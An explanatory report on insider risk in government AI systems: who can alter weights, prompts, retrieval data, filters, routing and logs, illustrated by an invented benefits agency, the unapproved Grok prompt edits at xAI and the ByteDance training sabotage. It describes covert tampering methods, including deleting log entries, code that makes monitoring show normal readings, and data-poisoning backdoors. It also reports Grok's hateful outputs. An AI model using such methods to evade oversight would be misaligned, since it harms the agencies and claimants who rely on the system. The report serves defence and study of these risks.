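# Privileged access and insider risk in government AI systems: who can change a model and how that is controlled

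## Who can change a government AI system

Government agencies use AI systems to search documents, draft letters, answer staff questions and, in some offices, recommend case outcomes. Most of the newer systems use a large language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to generate text in response to input. After these systems enter service, people continue to correct their instructions, add documents and replace one model with another. These changes require privileged access, which is permission beyond an ordinary user's to change a system, its data, its settings or other people's permissions. An administrator is anyone with privileged access to an AI system, whether an agency employee, a contractor, an engineer at a cloud provider or an employee of the company that supplied the model.

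Security practice has an old rule for such people, least privilege: each account gets only the permissions its task needs. The rule is harder to apply to a language model than to a payroll database. An assistant has many places where a small edit alters the answers that thousands of people get, and some of those edits are a sentence of plain English in a text box. (The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, makes US agencies write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence", so official titles differ by date: NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), a security project of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had "Securing AI Systems" in its title until 20 October.)

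### The parts of a deployed assistant

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of NIST, built a chatbot to search its own security guidance. *Developing the NCCoE Chatbot* (Booth, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) set out how the chatbot worked in April 2025. It was a small internal prototype, but it had several of the parts of a larger assistant.

The **weights** are at the bottom of the system. They are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. The NCCoE team downloaded Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion weights, from its maker, Meta, and ran it on a single machine in their lab. A change to the weights can alter any answer on any subject, and nobody will find it by reading 70 billion numbers. The supplier's training staff can make such a change before release, and anyone who can overwrite the stored file can make one afterwards. Users would soon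 report crude tampering because the model would produce nonsense, but they would have little reason to suspect training that shifted the answers on one narrow subject and left the rest intact.

RAND, a research institute, lists hashes and digital signatures among its security controls for model weights. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and altering even one number in the file changes the hash. Checking the hash confirms that the file is the one the supplier released, but does not detect faults that were already in it.

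Customers mostly change weights through **fine-tuning**, which means training an existing model further on new examples. Suppose an agency fine-tunes a model on several thousand old decision letters to teach it the house style. Someone who adds a few hundred letters that interpret one rule more harshly may produce a model that tends to do the same, and each added letter could pass for a real one when read alone. The people who can do this are often fairly junior. On Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, people with the mid-level OpenAI Contributor role can upload training files, create fine-tuned models and put them into service, but they cannot copy the service's keys or create content filters.

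The **system prompt** takes far less effort to change. It consists of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation with a model, and a new version normally takes effect with the next conversation. One added line ("if the applicant's address history has gaps, recommend further checks") changes outcomes without any training. The agency team or contractor that runs the product can usually edit the prompt. The supplier may keep another layer of instructions above theirs, and users rarely see any of this text.

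Agencies can at least ask what a system prompt contains. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a 2025 memo from White House budget director Vought, gave agencies rules for buying language models. Its rules address ideological bias rather than insider risk, but the two raise overlapping questions. An agency may require a supplier to disclose system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and modifications by third parties, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary, *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). A disclosure made at purchase covers only the prompt in use at that time, so later edits need separate notice.

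Many government assistants also draw on **retrieved documents**. The NCCoE chatbot's software, for example, splits each publication into pages and short passages and converts every passage into a list of 768 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the user's question in the same way and picks the three closest passages. The model drafts an answer from the first passage and revises it using the second and third. Anyone who can add or edit a page in that collection can therefore steer the answers on one topic without changing the model. Booth and colleagues list this threat, known as data poisoning, among their main concerns.

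Before showing an answer, their chatbot's software uses the model to check whether the retrieved passages support it, and withholds the answer if they don't. This catches invented answers, but not an answer that accurately repeats a falsified page, because the page supports it. The chatbot's page-level citations are more useful against this kind of tampering. A user who follows the link to the original publication will see the discrepancy, provided the culprit altered only the chatbot's copy.

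It can also be hard to tell who may add documents. Microsoft's guide to the Azure roles describes adding a data source as something Contributors can do beyond what ordinary users can, but the summary table in the same guide lists it for ordinary users too. OpenAI advises customers to check permissions by logging in with a non-owner account and testing what it can do, which seems the only safe way to settle such a question.

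**Output filters** are checks, separate from the model, that block certain answers. The supplier, the cloud provider and the agency may each run their own. If someone tightens a filter, users notice refusals on a subject but cannot tell whether a rule, a fault or a person caused them. A loosened filter shows no sign of the change until it lets through something it should have blocked. **Connected tools** let the model look things up or act, for example by fetching a claimant's record, sending a letter or updating a case. A contractor who maintains the lookup tool can make a sound model reach a wrong answer by having the tool return the wrong income, and the caseworker seldom sees the lookup behind the answer.

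**Version routing** is the setting that decides which model, and which version of it, answers a request. An administrator can change it for everyone or for a share of requests while users keep typing into the same window, though users sometimes notice. During 2026, the US Department of Defense moved its classified work off Anthropic's models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that Emil Michael, the department's research chief, said users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster than either ChatGPT or Anthropic's models. That was a well-publicised switch between companies. Users would be much less likely to notice if an administrator quietly moved one request in five to a nearly identical version of the same model.

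The last part is the **logs**, which record what users asked, what the system answered and what administrators did. Editing a log can hide other changes to the system, though it doesn't affect the system's answers. Logs may also never have been kept. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells customers of its model service to enable logging of model calls, so somebody at the agency has to remember to do it. Booth and colleagues still listed secure logging as future work.

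### Three places to run the model

The list of administrators depends on where the model runs, and it changes more than a casual reader of the contracts would expect.

In the simplest arrangement, the supplier hosts the model and agency staff reach it over the internet. The supplier's engineers control the weights, the routing, the default filters and the machines, while the agency controls its own prompts, files and accounts. On OpenAI's platform, an ordinary project member can write prompts, upload files, build document collections for retrieval and start fine-tuning jobs. An agency that wants to limit these permissions has to design narrower roles itself. A person's permissions on the platform are the union of all their roles, so adding a narrow role does not restrict someone who already has a broad one. For contractors, OpenAI suggests a group with no organisation-wide role and limited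 rights, such as read-only access, in particular projects.

In a government cloud, a cloud provider runs the model in facilities that the government has authorised for its data. The largest American example is the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal, which officials planned at its launch in December 2025 to offer to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by the end of August 2026 the portal offered Google's Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, all cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's top level for sensitive but unclassified data. ChatGPT on the portal includes custom GPTs, small assistants for which a user writes the standing instructions. Wherever colleagues can share one, its maker has become a minor administrator, possibly without knowing it. In September an official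 complained to Vincent that the portal had no API access and could not work inside an inbox. The official loses hours of productivity as a result, but an insider also has fewer connected tools to misuse.

A model's supplier may be unable to change it when another company hosts it. Amazon's Bedrock service offers other companies' models, and AWS's *Data protection* says that Amazon copies the supplier's software into accounts run by its own Bedrock team. The supplier has no access to those accounts, to the logs or to customers' conversations, so Amazon's engineers hold that access instead. The separation has had exceptions. AWS's *Data retention* describes a mode, required for certain models, in which Amazon retains conversations and may share them with the supplier. The version for Amazon's separate European cloud calls that mode "legacy" and describes another in which, according to AWS,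 its own staff review the content and the supplier does not. Reading conversations is a lesser power than changing the model, but an agency that wants to know who can read them has to check the terms for its model and region.

The agency's own administrators can also change a model, and the cloud provider's ready-made roles do not always separate managing a system from building on it. In Foundry, Microsoft's current platform for building on AI models, a manager with the Account Owner role can deploy models but cannot build anything in a project. Microsoft notes, however, that this manager can assign the Foundry User role, which allows building, to anyone, including themselves. According to Microsoft, fine-tuning needs two kinds of permission, which Account Owner and Foundry User together supply. A manager who starts with no right to build in a project can therefore assign themselves the second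 role, train a new version of the model and put it into service. Microsoft's strictest suggested set-up, which it calls full access isolation, still gives the administrator the Account Owner role, so protection depends on somebody noticing that the administrator has added the other role.

A classified network is cut off from the public internet, and everyone who works on it needs a security clearance, but a supplier may still be able to reach its model there. By contrast, Meta has no access to the NCCoE's downloaded Llama, even though it runs on an ordinary internal network. Its administrators are the people who can log in to one server. In the Pentagon's classified systems, Vincent found that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ between workspaces. Other contractors, such as the data firm Palantir, build the models into their own products, so their engineers also belong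 on the list of people who can change a system.

Suppliers can also regain access through the contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a classified deployment in which the company runs and updates the safety filters and has its own cleared engineers helping the government. OpenAI wrote this account to defend its deal, but contract documents also indicate close supplier involvement. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They cover July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes that became the basis of the tools now on classified networks. An outside researcher told Biddle that the companies' engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department. A central point in the dispute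 between Anthropic and the Pentagon was how much a supplier can still do once its model is on government networks.

Moving a model to a classified network therefore reduces the number of people who can change it, but does not determine who they are. Having fewer people also creates a risk, because cleared engineers are scarce and one person on a small team may end up with permissions that a larger team would divide.

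### Insiders, and outsiders who look like them

An insider is a person with authorised access who causes harm, either deliberately (a malicious insider) or by mistake (a careless insider). A careless insider might paste the wrong file, or edit the live system believing it to be the test copy. An outsider with stolen credentials is not an insider, but the system treats anyone who enters the right password as the account's owner, so all three can leave the same traces.

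An administrator log records which account made a change, but not who was using the account or why. For example, a log might show that the account *j.ortiz* replaced the live assistant's system prompt at 18:42 on a Thursday. The same entry would appear whether Ortiz wanted to change how the assistant treats a certain group of applicants, typed into the wrong browser tab by mistake, or lost the password to a stranger through a fake login page.

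Investigators would also want to know which device the login came from, whether anyone had requested a change that evening, what the account did in the next ten minutes, and what Ortiz says about it. None of this is conclusive, because an intruder using Ortiz's own laptop will match the usual device, and a malicious insider can claim to have made a mistake or say the account was stolen. It is harder to identify who acted when software or staff connect with an API key, a secret string that lets software use a service without a person logging in. If several people share the key, the log may show only which key was used, not who used it. Microsoft warns that on Foundry a key gives full access whatever role its holder has, so the division of roles does not apply to it.

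Each case needs a different remedy. Changing the password shuts out a thief but doesn't stop a malicious Ortiz, who will receive the new one. If there was a thief, suspending Ortiz punishes a victim and leaves the thief's other stolen accounts open. Keeping experiments and the live service in separate projects, as OpenAI advises, helps prevent the wrong-tab mistake.

### An invented example: the benefits agency

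The agency in this example is invented, as are its staff and numbers. It pays housing support, and its caseworkers use an AI assistant hosted in a government cloud. For each claim, the assistant retrieves the applicant's record and the relevant pages of the policy manual, then recommends paying the claim, refusing it, or holding it for further checks, which delays payment by six weeks. A caseworker signs every decision. Six roles have access to the system, and a separate identity office grants their permissions.

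| Part | Caseworker | Policy editor | Agency service owner | Contractor's platform administrator | Cloud engineer | Supplier's release engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | no | no | no | no | with approval | with approval |
| System prompt | no | no | alone | alone | no | no |
| Fine-tuning data | no | no | no | with approval | no | no |
| Retrieved documents | no | alone | no | alone | no | no |
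| Output filters | no | no | alone | no | no | with approval |
| Connected tools | no | no | no | alone | no | no |
| Version routing | no | no | no | alone | with approval | no |
| Logs | no | no | reads only | alone | with approval | no |

"Alone" means that one account can make the change; "with approval" means that a second person has to agree first.

The supplier's engineer can alter the model's weights, and through them anything the model does, but needs another person's agreement and cannot alter the logs. The policy editor can rewrite the manual alone, though caseworkers who know the manual would see the new wording. The service owner can rewrite the system prompt and loosen the filters, and a log that the service owner can read but not alter records both changes.

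Only the contractor's platform administrator account can both change a part of the system that shapes the assistant's answers and control the record of that change. An account needs both powers to change decisions without being detected. This one can create a second copy of the assistant with one extra line in its system prompt, send that copy a fifth of the claims, and delete all the related log entries.

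The caseworkers probably wouldn't notice the change. Suppose 80 of them handle 2,000 claims a week, 25 each, and the assistant normally recommends further checks for 10% of claims, or 200. The altered copy handles 400 of the claims and recommends checks for 15% of them, 60 instead of 40, so 20 more households a week wait six weeks for their money. Each caseworker sees only about one extra hold a month, with a plausible reason attached. The change would also be hard to detect in the agency's total for a single week, because chance alone typically moves that total by about 13 (one standard deviation). After four weeks, 80 extra households have been delayed, compared with a chance variation of about 27, and anyone tracking the total should notice if the mix of claims has stayed steady.

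Under least privilege, a contractor gets only the access its job requires. It needs control of the tools to keep them running, but it does not need the right to delete logs, so a copy of every log entry should go straight to a store that the agency's security staff run and the contractor cannot alter. Prompt changes can wait for a second person's approval, which security engineers call dual authorisation. Routing changes sometimes cannot wait, because if the model fails at night, someone has to redirect requests at once, and the person on call works for the contractor. The usual compromise, a form of privileged access management, is to grant that person permission to change the routing for an hour and record how it is used.

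The contractor, acting alone, could still make the lookup tool return a false income. But the security staff's copy of the log would now contain the figure the tool returned, so anyone who compared it with the applicant's record would find the difference. The agency has to assign someone to compare them.

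## Unapproved prompt changes at xAI

Twice in early 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and xAI said each time that nobody had approved the change. Grok has its own app and also replies to users who tag it on X, Musk's social network. The changes were to a public product, not a government system, but whoever made them did what the contractor in the benefits agency could do, which was to change everybody's answers by editing a few words.

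### February 2025: a line about Musk and Trump

In February, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" was added to Grok's system prompt. Grok had been naming the two men as leading spreaders of false claims on X, and it briefly stopped. The cause was easy to find because xAI did not hide its prompts. An X user posting as Wyatt Walls shared screenshots of the line, according to VentureBeat.

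Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the line and said the company had removed it once people pointed it out. According to Fortune (2025), he said an employee who thought the line would help had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Outsiders had seen the line, but they had only Babuschkin's account of who added it and why. If his account was accurate, one person at xAI could rewrite the instructions for every user without a colleague's agreement.

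Removing the line may not have brought the old answers back. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) described tests from April in which Grok no longer repeated its criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had stayed the same. The Decoder suspected further training or some adjustment of the outputs, but this is a guess, since Grok also draws on live posts and web pages, which change daily and could also explain the difference. When someone asked xAI to be open about controls besides the prompt as well, Babuschkin answered "Good point".

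### May 2025: South Africa in every answer

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. That day, Grok answered questions about a baseball player's salary and the renaming of a streaming service with passages about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that Musk has often promoted. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Newsday (2025) that she gave Grok a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?", and it replied about the debate over attacks on white farmers.

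Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, first documented the behaviour, and journalists at two other outlets reproduced it. Within hours the replies stopped and somebody deleted many of them, which also removed much of the public evidence. xAI restored the earlier prompt but gave no explanation until late on Thursday, when it announced that an "unauthorized modification" had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". It said the change had "circumvented" its existing review process for prompt changes, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

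Outsiders could confirm the replies and roughly when they ended, but not the wording of the edit, because xAI described it without quoting it. Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci an alleged text, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warned against relying on it, since chatbots make things up, including about themselves. Golbeck had better evidence for a planted instruction, because chatbot answers normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points. She thought whoever wrote the instruction had made a mistake that caused it to come up far more often than intended. A more careful edit, confined to questions about South Africa, could have lasted much longer.

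No one outside xAI could check who made the change, either. WSVN noted that xAI did not name the employee responsible, but xAI's description of the change did not say that an employee had made it. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide* speculated that Musk might have made it himself, because Grok had contradicted a post he shared on the subject the day before. Gizmodo conceded that it had no proof and that staff might have altered Grok to please him. The remedy depends on who made the change, because a review that stops an ordinary employee may not stop the company's owner.

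### Whether the promised remedies held

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review. It also promised a team, on duty around the clock, to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed.

xAI posted the first prompts that same Thursday. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it updated code that fed into the Grok bot on X, and Grok began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched the bot off after 16 hours and later apologised. Its engineers had tested the instructions to find the lines responsible. According to their findings, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update had brought back a set of retired instructions, including one telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people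 who are politically correct".

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, looked for that sentence in the prompts xAI had published and reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that it was not there. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and he advised the company to update it automatically with each release. Until then, readers of the GitHub page could not tell whether Grok was running on the prompts xAI had chosen to post.

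The explanation may also be incomplete. Willison had first suspected a different line, which xAI had published, and another developer, Ian Bicking, doubted that a prompt edit alone could push a well-trained model so far. In a 12 July post reproduced by Maginative, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The company's owner was apparently working on the prompt himself, and he did not mention a reviewer.

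On monitoring, xAI said its staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. Any night shift on duty did not get the bot switched off before the afternoon. The promise of review is the hardest to judge, because xAI did not say in the passages Engadget quoted whether anybody had reviewed the code update, and outsiders cannot inspect the company's release system.

Publication let outsiders see a prompt change at least once. In mid-July 2025 xAI found that its new model, Grok 4, was searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own. The company added an instruction against this and posted the change, so Willison could quote the new line word for word in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*. But xAI seems to have published less regularly since then. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists xAI as publishing its prompts regularly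 but gives December 2025 as the last update to its prompt page. The prompts may not have changed in those five months, but xAI had altered them several times that July alone. In April 2026 Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the prompts of its chat products.

xAI's machine-written encyclopedia, Grokipedia, stopped reviewing edits in April 2026 without announcing it, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). That review process had nothing to do with Grok's prompt, but its unannounced end is a reason to want continuing evidence that a review is still running.

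### How Grok reached the government

xAI's prototype agreement with the Pentagon dates from July 2025, the month of the MechaHitler episode, and Grok was on the GenAI.mil portal by the end of August 2026. The company now calls itself SpaceXSI, and the website that carries SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) lists a government product beside its business one.

All three incidents concerned the public bot on X, and a government version can have its own prompt and release process. The two may still share some text. The GitHub page includes instructions that xAI inserts before the prompts of customers who connect their own software to Grok. OpenAI appears to do something similar. In August 2025 Willison sent GPT-5 a request through its API with his own system prompt, and the model still gave the day's date, which he had not supplied. An agency with full control of its own prompt can therefore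 still get different answers if the supplier edits the text it inserts.

### Change control, step by step

Change control is the procedure an edit follows from idea to live system. Suppose the service owner at the benefits agency wants the assistant to accept digital bank statements, because the policy manual now allows them. The owner writes the new sentence in a stored copy of the prompt and attaches the reason. The storage software keeps every earlier version and highlights the changed words.

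An independent reviewer, who neither wrote the edit nor works for the person who did, then compares the edit's wording with the stated reason. A reviewer needs no technical skill to ask why a change about bank statements also mentions gaps in an applicant's address history. Anyone who asked a similar question about the February line at xAI would have seen the problem.

Next, automated behaviour tests run 1,000 old claims through the assistant with each version of the prompt and compare the recommendations. If the new wording raised the share of claims held for checks from 10% to 15%, about 150 claims would be held instead of about 100, too large a jump to be explained by chance. Tests of this kind would have exposed the May edit within minutes, since Grok brought up South Africa whatever the question. They are less likely to catch narrow edits. If a change spoils one answer in a thousand,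 100 test questions have only about a 10% chance of revealing it, and testers need roughly 3,000 for a 95% chance. Outsiders know little about the tests xAI ran in 2025. Fortune's *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4* (2025) pointed out that the company released Grok 4 that July without a safety report.

If the tests pass, the agency can send the new prompt a small share of real claims before the rest. MLOps Community's *Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong*, a practitioner's response to the May incident, recommends such a staged release, using measurements to decide when to reverse it. At 5% of the agency's 2,000 weekly claims, the new version would handle 100, or 20 a working day. If it started holding half of them, staff would see about ten holds on the first day instead of two. A rise from 10% to 15% would add only five holds in the week, and the weekly count typically varies by three through chance.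 A small staged release therefore limits the harm from gross faults but cannot replace the comparison on old claims.

At each release, the software records the exact prompt text, who proposed it, who approved it and when it went live. It also keeps the previous version so staff can roll back with one command. A rollback corrects only future answers. It does not release claims that were already held, and the agency needs the log to find the affected households.

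### Review by policy and review by software

At many organisations, all of this is written policy, but several people can still edit the live system directly. The account *j.ortiz* can then replace the prompt at 18:42, and the agency can discipline Ortiz afterwards if somebody notices. The agency could instead give permission to change the prompt only to the release software. The software checks the hash of the submitted text against the list of approved texts and rejects any text that doesn't match, even an approved prompt with one line added. Ortiz's attempt then fails, and the security staff get an alert.

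xAI's word "circumvented" fits several different failures. Somebody may have had direct access to the live prompt, or used an account exempt from the rule, or talked a colleague into approving the edit unread. The company did not say which, so outsiders cannot tell whether its new checks closed the gap.

In the July episode, a code update introduced retired instructions into the bot, so locking the prompt file alone might not have stopped them. The release system also has to check the full text that the code assembles and sends to the model.

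### Two people, and the ways that fails

Requiring a reviewer's approval before the software will act is a form of dual authorisation. Separation of duties is a broader control that divides permissions among roles so that no single person can both make a harmful change and hide it. An agency might let the service owner write prompts, a second team release them and the security staff keep the logs. Dual authorisation is weak without that separation, because two people who approve each other's edits and control the log can together make a harmful change and hide it.

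Both controls fail when employees collude, and they can also fail when employees share a motive without conspiring. If two employees both believe that their boss would welcome an edit, each will approve it in good faith. A reviewer from another department or from the customer's side is less likely to share that motive, but may still give way to an order from a senior official.

Rubber-stamping is probably more common. A reviewer who gets 40 requests a week, nearly all harmless, soon stops reading them. Managers can occasionally submit an edit with a planted fault to see whether the reviewer objects. They can also reduce the number of requests by letting trivial changes, such as a corrected phone number, skip review if they pass tests.

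An administrator who can edit the two-approval rule can bypass it by switching off the second approval, releasing a prompt and switching the requirement back on. The prompt's own history may show nothing odd. Changing the rule should therefore also need two approvals, and should immediately alert people whom the administrator does not manage. Somebody still has to hold the account that can rebuild the whole system after a failure, but an agency can at least split that account's password between two people and treat every login as an incident.

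These controls don't protect the public from a bad decision that everybody approved. Two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies in November 2026 over Grok's sexualised images, alleging that Grok had a mode built to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). If the allegation is right, the mode was a product decision, and a reviewer checking whether it had been approved would have found that it had.

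### Urgent fixes

Engineers object that review delays changes when they are most urgent. While Grok was publicly posting replies that praised Hitler, it would have posted more of them with each hour spent waiting for a second person's approval.

The objection is a good argument against requiring two people for everything, but the quickest remedies rarely involve new text. Staff can switch the assistant off or return to the last approved version, and an agency can let one person on call do either at any hour. Both actions still need to be logged, since someone could misuse a rollback to bring back an old flaw. In July, rolling back the prompt file alone might not have helped, because the fault came in through the code, so switching the bot off was the safe choice.

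Sometimes an emergency requires new wording, for example when a court strikes down a benefit rate and the assistant has to stop quoting it that day. An emergency procedure lets one person release the new text immediately. The software alerts the security staff and removes the edit after, say, 24 hours unless a second person has reviewed and approved it. An insider can invent an emergency to keep an unapproved edit live for those 24 hours, so the reviewer has to check the reason for the rush as well as the wording. If staff use the emergency procedure most weeks, the ordinary review is too slow, and the agency should fix that first.

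## Sabotage of model training at ByteDance

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, dismissed an intern for disrupting colleagues' training runs. Interference with training can go on for months before anyone suspects that a person is causing it, whereas the unapproved edits to Grok were a few lines of text that xAI could remove within minutes of finding them. No government system was at risk in the ByteDance case, but it shows what an insider in a training team can do, and the companies that supply agencies also have teams in which many people share machines, storage and code.

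The intern, Tian Keyu, had worked in ByteDance's commercial technology team since 2021. He admits interfering with a colleague's work, but he, the company and his former colleagues disagree about how much he interfered, for how long and why.

### Three accounts of the interference

ByteDance said in an internal notice of 5 November 2024 that Tian Keyu, an intern, was unhappy with how his team shared out its resources, and that in June and July he wrote and altered code to attack the training of a research project. The notice is quoted in ifeng's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026). The company had already confirmed his dismissal in October, after posts about it spread on Chinese social media, as Fortune (2024) reported. Some posts claimed that he had disrupted 8,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in training, and had cost ByteDance more than $10 million. ByteDance called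 those figures greatly exaggerated. According to TechNode (2024), it also said the tampering had not affected official projects or other business.

Tian gave his version in a podcast in October 2026. Yang (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, quotes him as saying that he manually stopped another intern's programs about five times in roughly ten days, using a script that GPT had written. He said this intern had been shutting down other people's jobs while the managers did nothing. He rejects the word "poisoning", which the Chinese press uses for the case.

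Less than 13 hours after the podcast, Tian's former colleagues published a statement of more than 10,000 characters, which five of them signed by name, according to *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. They say he sabotaged two projects from March to July 2024. The first, an image generator called LlamaGen, used fewer than 100 GPUs and depended on the output of a separate text model, which Tian supplied. They say he mixed random noise into that model, so LlamaGen never learned to connect words with pictures. The second, a video generator called Goku, ran on several hundred GPUs. They say he altered the training software on those machines so that runs crashed or slowly went wrong.

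The colleagues have a grievance against Tian, since they say they lost months of work because of him. Neither he nor ByteDance had responded to the new details when ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) was published on 13 October. ifeng looked up three of the named witnesses and found that two were joint first authors on the Goku work. Tian has a reason to play the episode down, since he had just raised nearly $30 million for a new company, and ByteDance had a similar reason in 2024. His explanation also fits LlamaGen badly, because that project ran before the team had much to compete for. On Goku, the colleagues argue, according to Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026), that a jammed run leaves its GPUs idle without freeing them for anyone else.

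Even by Tian's own account, one intern could shut down another intern's training, and that other intern could shut down everyone else's. Neither needed that permission for research. According to his colleagues, Tian also logged in to a machine he was not supposed to use and replaced installed software, which requires administrator rights.

### How long it took to trace

According to the statement, Goku's engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock from May to July, with handover meetings every morning and evening. They suspected the network, the hardware and the arithmetic in their own code. Tian attended the meetings and belonged to the chat group where they discussed what to test next. The colleagues believe he changed his code to evade their tests.

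On 30 July an engineer checking a machine that kept failing noticed that somebody had altered a standard piece of training software on it. The login records showed that only the machine's owners and Tian had logged in. When asked why he had done so, Tian said he wanted to study the code. The next day a colleague found scripts in Tian's personal folder that matched many of the earlier faults. ByteDance's security staff questioned him in August, and the company then dismissed him.

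The tracing took about two days once somebody had looked at the installed software, but getting that far took up to two months by ByteDance's dates and nearly five by the colleagues'. LlamaGen's lead researcher had earlier solved his own problem by downloading a fresh copy of the text model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and nobody suspected sabotage at that point. Nobody had a reason to read the company's code history, where the colleagues say the code that added the noise had been recorded under Tian's name since March.

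### The lawsuit

ByteDance sued Tian in Beijing's Haidian District court, which accepted the case on 25 November 2024. The company asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Chinese companies often sue employees, but The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case* (2024) called it unusual to sue an intern, and for so much. A company insider told ifeng that ByteDance sued because Tian kept blaming another intern and had complained to the police of slander. Tian now says that he never denied what he did and that he went to the police to find out who was writing the posts.

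The court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected its demands for damages and an apology. Tian says the sum equals three years of his wages plus the company's legal costs, while ifeng and Huxiu report the loss of his wages as a separate penalty. Because the award was for breach of contract, it does not settle whether the interference lasted ten days or five months. ByteDance appealed, and the higher court had not ruled by mid-October 2026.

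Another Chinese saboteur received a much harsher punishment. In Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model, an engineer surnamed Wang was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison and had to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan, according to Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026).

### Why tampering with training is hard to see

Unlike a prompt edit, a change made during training leaves no sentence for a reviewer to read, and its effect may not appear until days later, after the team has adjusted several other things.

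Training runs also fail without sabotage. Huxiu cites Meta's figures for Llama 3, whose training on 16,384 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. With equally reliable parts, a cluster of 800 GPUs would stop roughly every two and a half days. The colleagues say Goku at first broke down every couple of days, which would have looked like normal hardware trouble. Later it could barely run for two or three hours. That is about 20 times Meta's failure rate per GPU, and in hindsight it suggested a cause other than worn hardware, though a new and badly tuned system can also fail often.

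According to the statement, some of the altered code also made the team's monitoring screens show normal readings while the model was getting worse. Engineers who suspect that a machine has been tampered with therefore need measurements from software they have newly installed.

Even so, Goku's team knew that something was wrong, because the runs kept failing. An insider who wanted a finished model to favour one group of claimants would want training to succeed, so failed runs would be unlikely to expose the tampering.

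### How few poisoned documents are enough

In research, model training is usually sabotaged through data poisoning, which here means tampering with training examples rather than retrieved documents. The result is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular name or phrase. Ordinary tests do not contain the trigger, so the model passes them.

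A few hundred poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model even when the rest of its training data is very large. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, showed this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

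The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Making a model produce gibberish is a crude goal, and a subtler behaviour may need more examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether any would survive the safety training that suppliers normally add before release. But one person could write 250 documents. The hard part for an outsider is getting them into the dataset, which an insider with permission to add data can do directly.

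Spot checks are less likely to catch planted data as the dataset grows. Suppose an insider plants 250 letters among the benefits agency's fine-tuning data, and a reviewer reads 200 letters at random. The reviewer will see about ten of the planted letters if the dataset holds 5,000, but has only about a 39% chance of seeing any if it holds 100,000. The backdoor may work just as well in the larger dataset.

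### Examples that look harmless

Even a reviewer who finds the planted examples may test them and conclude that they do nothing. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor when mixed with similar clean data.

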